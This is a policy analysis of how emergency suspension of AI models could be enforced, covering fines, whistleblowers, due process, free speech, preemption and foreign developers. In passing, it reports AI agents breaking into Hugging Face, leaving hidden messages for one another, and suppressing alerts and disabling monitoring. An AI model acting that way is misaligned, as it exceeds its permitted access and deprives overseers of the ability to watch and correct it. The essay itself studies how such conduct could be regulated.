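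Later polls of the American public show broad support for all three responses. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% supported requiring an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. The nine-point gap is small, given how much more drastic a block is than a review. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, so all of these percentages are rough.

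Neither poll included a question on whether people would still support blocks if two out of three were mistakes, or if a block cut off a service they used every day.

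## Enforcement and legal limits

Each of these sequences begins when someone establishes that a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer usually holds the evidence. Even a well-designed trigger has no effect if no one outside the company knows it has been met.

### How an authority finds out

Authorities learn most of what they know from developers. Besides reporting incidents, large developers in California must every three months send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the National Law Review. These summaries may help officials write better rules, but they come too late to trigger a suspension. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, KQED reports.

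A victim may disclose an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, though a victim often can't tell whose model attacked it.

Employees may be the first to know of a substantial danger or a violation of SB 53, and the California Legislature's text requires a large developer to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting either. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the employees a developer must notify of their rights each year are those who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains a package service and notices AI agents leaving one another messages there may not be among them.

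A whistleblower in California also has little to gain. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that a whistleblower who sues can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees. US securities law, by contrast, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects in large cases. But an award of 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which is not much for a researcher who may never work at a leading developer again.

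The Great American AI Act draft would give whistleblower protection to contractors as well as employees, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It covers reports of violations of federal law, so someone who reported a danger that broke no federal rule might have no protection. SB 53 protects fewer people but covers reports of dangers that are legal. A good law would protect everyone the draft does and also cover reports of legal dangers.

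An authority that already suspects a problem can demand records. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would likewise let the Secretary of Homeland Security demand documents and testimony under oath.

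To use a subpoena, officials have to know what to ask for. In June 2026 no official would have thought to ask OpenAI about a message board for agents. Routine inspections, or resident evaluators like those in California's ASSURE Act, don't require officials to suspect a problem first. The Kill Switch Act mentions on-site inspection only for verifying that a company has obeyed an order.

### Staying below the threshold on paper

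If the legal trigger is a finding that a model can do something dangerous, a developer can most easily avoid it by not testing the model. The law can prevent this by treating a missing result as a bad one. Many US states do this with drunk driving by automatically suspending the license of a driver who refuses a breath test. An AI law could restrict any model whose developer had not finished a published list of tests by a set date.

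Developers can't avoid a well-drafted compute threshold by splitting training into stages. SB 53 counts later modifications together with the original run. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July FRONTIER Act counts only "substantial" modifications, which leaves a gap. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds five rounds of 4 × 10²⁴ each, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. But if no single round is substantial, the official count stays at 9 × 10²⁵.

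Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer has a large model write training data for a smaller one, which picks up much of the larger model's ability. Training the smaller model might take only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, below the US threshold of 10²⁶. Counting the operations used to write the data adds little, because a trillion-parameter model uses roughly 2 × 10²⁴ to write a trillion tokens, or 2% of the threshold. A compute threshold therefore needs to be combined with a capability test.

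A developer can't easily hide a very large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 116 days on ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chip supplier, the cloud company and the electric utility would all have records, and none of them has the developer's reasons to conceal the run.

A developer can also avoid the Kill Switch Act entirely by keeping a model in internal use, because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The FRONTIER Act would be harder to avoid this way, since it would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict that use. Keeping a model internal means giving up sales, but a company may accept that if it is using the model to build its successor.

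### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The smallest company that SB 53 or the Kill Switch Act would cover has annual revenue of about $500 million, or $1.37 million a day.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | For Anthropic | For the smallest covered company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue | 18 hours of revenue |
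| RAISE Act and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes | 18 hours, then about two days |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days of the previous year's revenue | €15 million, which may exceed its turnover, since the act sets no minimum revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | 5% of daily revenue | No minimum revenue, so possibly more than the company earns |
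| Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 11% of daily revenue | About 15 times daily revenue |

The state fines are far too small to influence a large developer's decisions. A fine deters a company only if it exceeds the gain from the violation divided by the chance of having to pay. If skipping a safety test earned a developer $100 million and the authority caught half of such cases, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. Under SB 53, fines would reach that figure only after about 200 violations, and the act is unclear about what counts as one violation.

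The EU bases its fines on a percentage of the previous year's revenue, so they grow with the company after a delay. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If that quarter was typical of the year, a 3% fine imposed in 2026 would be about $168 million, which the company now earns in less than a day. A 3% fine imposed in 2027 would be many times larger.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a large developer could profit from defying a suspension. If a suspended model brought in 30% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would earn about $55 million a day by keeping it on sale and pay at most $20 million in fines. But the Secretary could ask the attorney general to sue, and executives who ignored a court order would risk being held in contempt, which would make the size of the fines less important.

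Twenty-five days of fines at the maximum rate would equal a year's revenue for the smallest covered company. The U.S. House text requires the Secretary to weigh the company's culpability, its good faith and whether it disclosed the violation, but doesn't mention its size. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) that the Constitution forbids a fine grossly disproportionate to the offense, so a court might reduce such a penalty. A maximum of 10% of daily worldwide revenue would be simpler and wouldn't go out of date as companies grew. The maximum would then be $18.5 million for Anthropic and $137,000 for the smallest company.

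Under the Kill Switch Act, a company commits no violation if a technical defect caused the problem and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception is reasonable for a missing report. Read literally, though, it would also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed in an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within those 30 days.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could publish its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex but could not take it to court. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed.

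California's largest case rests on older law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's lawsuit of November 16 alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the company's tests as "unsafe experiments".

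Taking away profits solves the problem of small fines because the penalty depends on what the company gained, but the process is slow. California counties and cities used the same nuisance doctrine against lead paint makers in a case that began in 2000 and was settled in 2019.

OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a challenge that every major lab has identified. Other companies' models have broken into outside systems, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. A better reason for concern about the lawsuit is that it relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If candor leads to lawsuits, other developers may disclose less. Reducing penalties for self-reported violations, as the Kill Switch Act would allow, is a sensible answer.

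Fifteen states have also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI Following AI Security Breach*. The European Commission has publicly only requested information.

### Suspension without a prior hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process, which usually means holding a hearing first. An automatic suspension leaves no time for a hearing.

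The Supreme Court has allowed suspension before a hearing where waiting is dangerous and a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law under which officials shut down a mine at once if they found an imminent danger to the public. Mine operators could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) is closer to automatic suspension. Massachusetts law required the state to suspend the license of any driver who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. In a five-to-four decision, the Court upheld the law because the driver could get a hearing immediately afterward.

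Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts in such cases weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and how strongly the public interest favors acting without that procedure. AI suspensions are most open to challenge on the risk of mistakes. Officials can easily establish that a driver refused a test, but in the example of 140 flagged models, two thirds were harmless.

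An automatic rule also limits what the hearing can be about. In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), a man on a public register of sex offenders sought a hearing to prove that he wasn't dangerous. The Court held that he had no right to one, because the state listed all such offenders regardless of whether they were dangerous. By the same reasoning, if completing a simulated attack triggered the rule, a developer could dispute whether its model had completed the attack but could not demand a hearing on whether the model was dangerous overall. This would make hearings faster, but a badly chosen trigger would do more harm because developers could not escape it by showing that their models were safe.

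The July FRONTIER Act has the best due process protections of the federal bills, although it creates a discretionary power instead of an automatic response. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem if there was time. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at an expedited hearing if the developer asked for one.

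The Kill Switch Act offers much less procedural protection. It guarantees a company a hearing before a $2 million fine, but not before or after a shutdown, which could cost the company far more.

### Model weights and free speech

Developers may also argue that a model is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court found that the government could not require a license to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

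In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court held that the government may regulate what code does even if the code is also speech, and upheld an order against posting a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. Suspending a hosted model because it can break into networks fits this reasoning well. A trigger based on what a model tells people, such as how to grow a pathogen, would look more like a restriction on content, which courts examine much more strictly.

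A ban on publishing model weights would most resemble the restriction on publishing source code in *Bernstein*. But programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that convey almost nothing to a reader.

Reviews and audits raise a different speech problem because they can force companies to publish information. At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block a California training-data disclosure law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require plain factual disclosures in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report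 how they defined and handled hate speech.

A safety report contains facts, such as test scores, and statements closer to opinion, such as a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. A law can avoid much of the difficulty by having developers publish only the facts and send sensitive material to an agency in confidence.

### Private auditors with public power

If an auditor's finding automatically suspended a model, a private organization would exercise government power over another company. The Supreme Court struck down such an arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where Congress had let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors.

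Private bodies may still advise. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a revised law in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. It ruled similarly in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company helps calculate telephone fees under a federal agency's supervision. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. A licensed private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary, who makes the decision.

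This makes the response less automatic, since the Secretary may decline. A stricter law could limit the Secretary to checking whether the auditor's evidence met the statutory trigger, and require suspension of the model if it did. A public official would still order the suspension, but couldn't refuse for political or commercial reasons.

### State laws and interstate commerce

The Constitution limits how far states can burden interstate trade. The White House says states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A draft presidential order from late 2025 had already listed interstate commerce among the grounds for suing states, as IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports.

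The strongest precedent for the states is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how businesses operate in other states.

A state that suspends sales of a model to its own residents is in a similar position. It would have more trouble stopping a company in another state from training a model or using it internally. California has an advantage because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there. Illinois and Massachusetts would have to rely more on the companies' sales to their residents.

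### Proportionality and the right to be heard in the EU

EU law has no exact equivalent of these objections, but it requires any restriction to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose and no harsher than necessary. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists disagreed about the danger, but it held that a merely hypothetical risk is not enough. A failed capability test would probably show more than a hypothetical risk, while a large amount of training compute alone might not justify a recall.

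A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterward. An automatic suspension in EU law would need a similar exception.

### A ban that the president did not enforce

Even a valid automatic rule needs someone to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from US app stores on January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The ban required no further official findings about the app. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

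TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day. On January 20, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then repeatedly extended the delay until a deal for the US business closed a year later. The law had allowed one extension of up to 90 days.

Courts seldom make the government enforce a law. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they presume that the decision belongs to the agency, although Congress can limit that discretion with clear instructions. Giving other officials the power to sue is a more practical safeguard. The Great American AI Act draft would let state attorneys general share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act would also let them help enforce reporting and audit requirements, but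 apparently not emergency orders, where a president's reluctance to act could do the most damage.

### Federal preemption

A valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. So far the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a new statute. A December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some of them would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

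EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. It is right about the president. Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with authority from Congress and a binding regulation, which a policy statement is not. Pressure on states may work anyway. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker version before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

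Congress could settle which AI rules states may enforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft, released in June by three House members from each party, proposed a three-year bar on state rules for AI model development. The draft would have made the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws national. States could still have regulated what happens at or after deployment and applied product liability and other general laws.

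Under the distinction between development and deployment, a state could no longer set its own rules for safety frameworks or audits, but it might still be able to suspend a model already on sale. California's proposed shutdown power would therefore be more likely to survive than SB 53.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework yet but thinks its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. No one introduced the draft in that form. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, preempts a narrower set of state rules, those on audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It also dropped the three-year limit. ARI objects that the state rules would end immediately, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to build.

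In November Trahan proposed reversing the approach, so that federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu also opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling. A minimum makes more sense while nobody knows which rules work, because states can try stronger ones without leaving residents of other states unprotected. The drawback is that developers would still face requirements that differ by state.

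Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that Democrats will control the House from January, but any bill would also have to survive a presidential veto. The state laws remain in force until Congress passes legislation.

### Developers abroad

A US order to an American developer can affect users everywhere. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, customers in Europe lost access too. An order from Italy or the European Commission would normally affect only users in that jurisdiction, even if the model were causing the same harm elsewhere.

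As written, the American bills would also cover foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act applies to any company in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the Kill Switch Act isn't limited to American companies. But US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Orders under the bills would therefore probably reach only services for American users and models running on American servers.

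Regulators find it harder to get evidence from developers abroad than to get them to obey orders. The Kill Switch Act would allow investigations in other countries if they are "consistent with applicable law". China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without the Chinese government's permission, so a Chinese developer might be unable to hand over its test records even if it wanted to.

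A law can cover models trained abroad by requiring developers to submit them for testing before offering them to American customers. The EU already requires foreign developers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact.

If a foreign company ignored an order, the government could penalize the businesses that connect it to customers. The TikTok law exposed app stores and hosting companies to fines of up to $5,000 for each American user, or up to $5 billion for an app with a million American users. Few businesses would take that risk for a foreign chatbot, at least if they thought the government would collect the fines.

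Blocking domestic access to a model mainly protects people from what they or others in their country might do with it. It would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack an American hospital, or the model from attacking one on its own. Preventing such attacks requires action by the country where the model runs.
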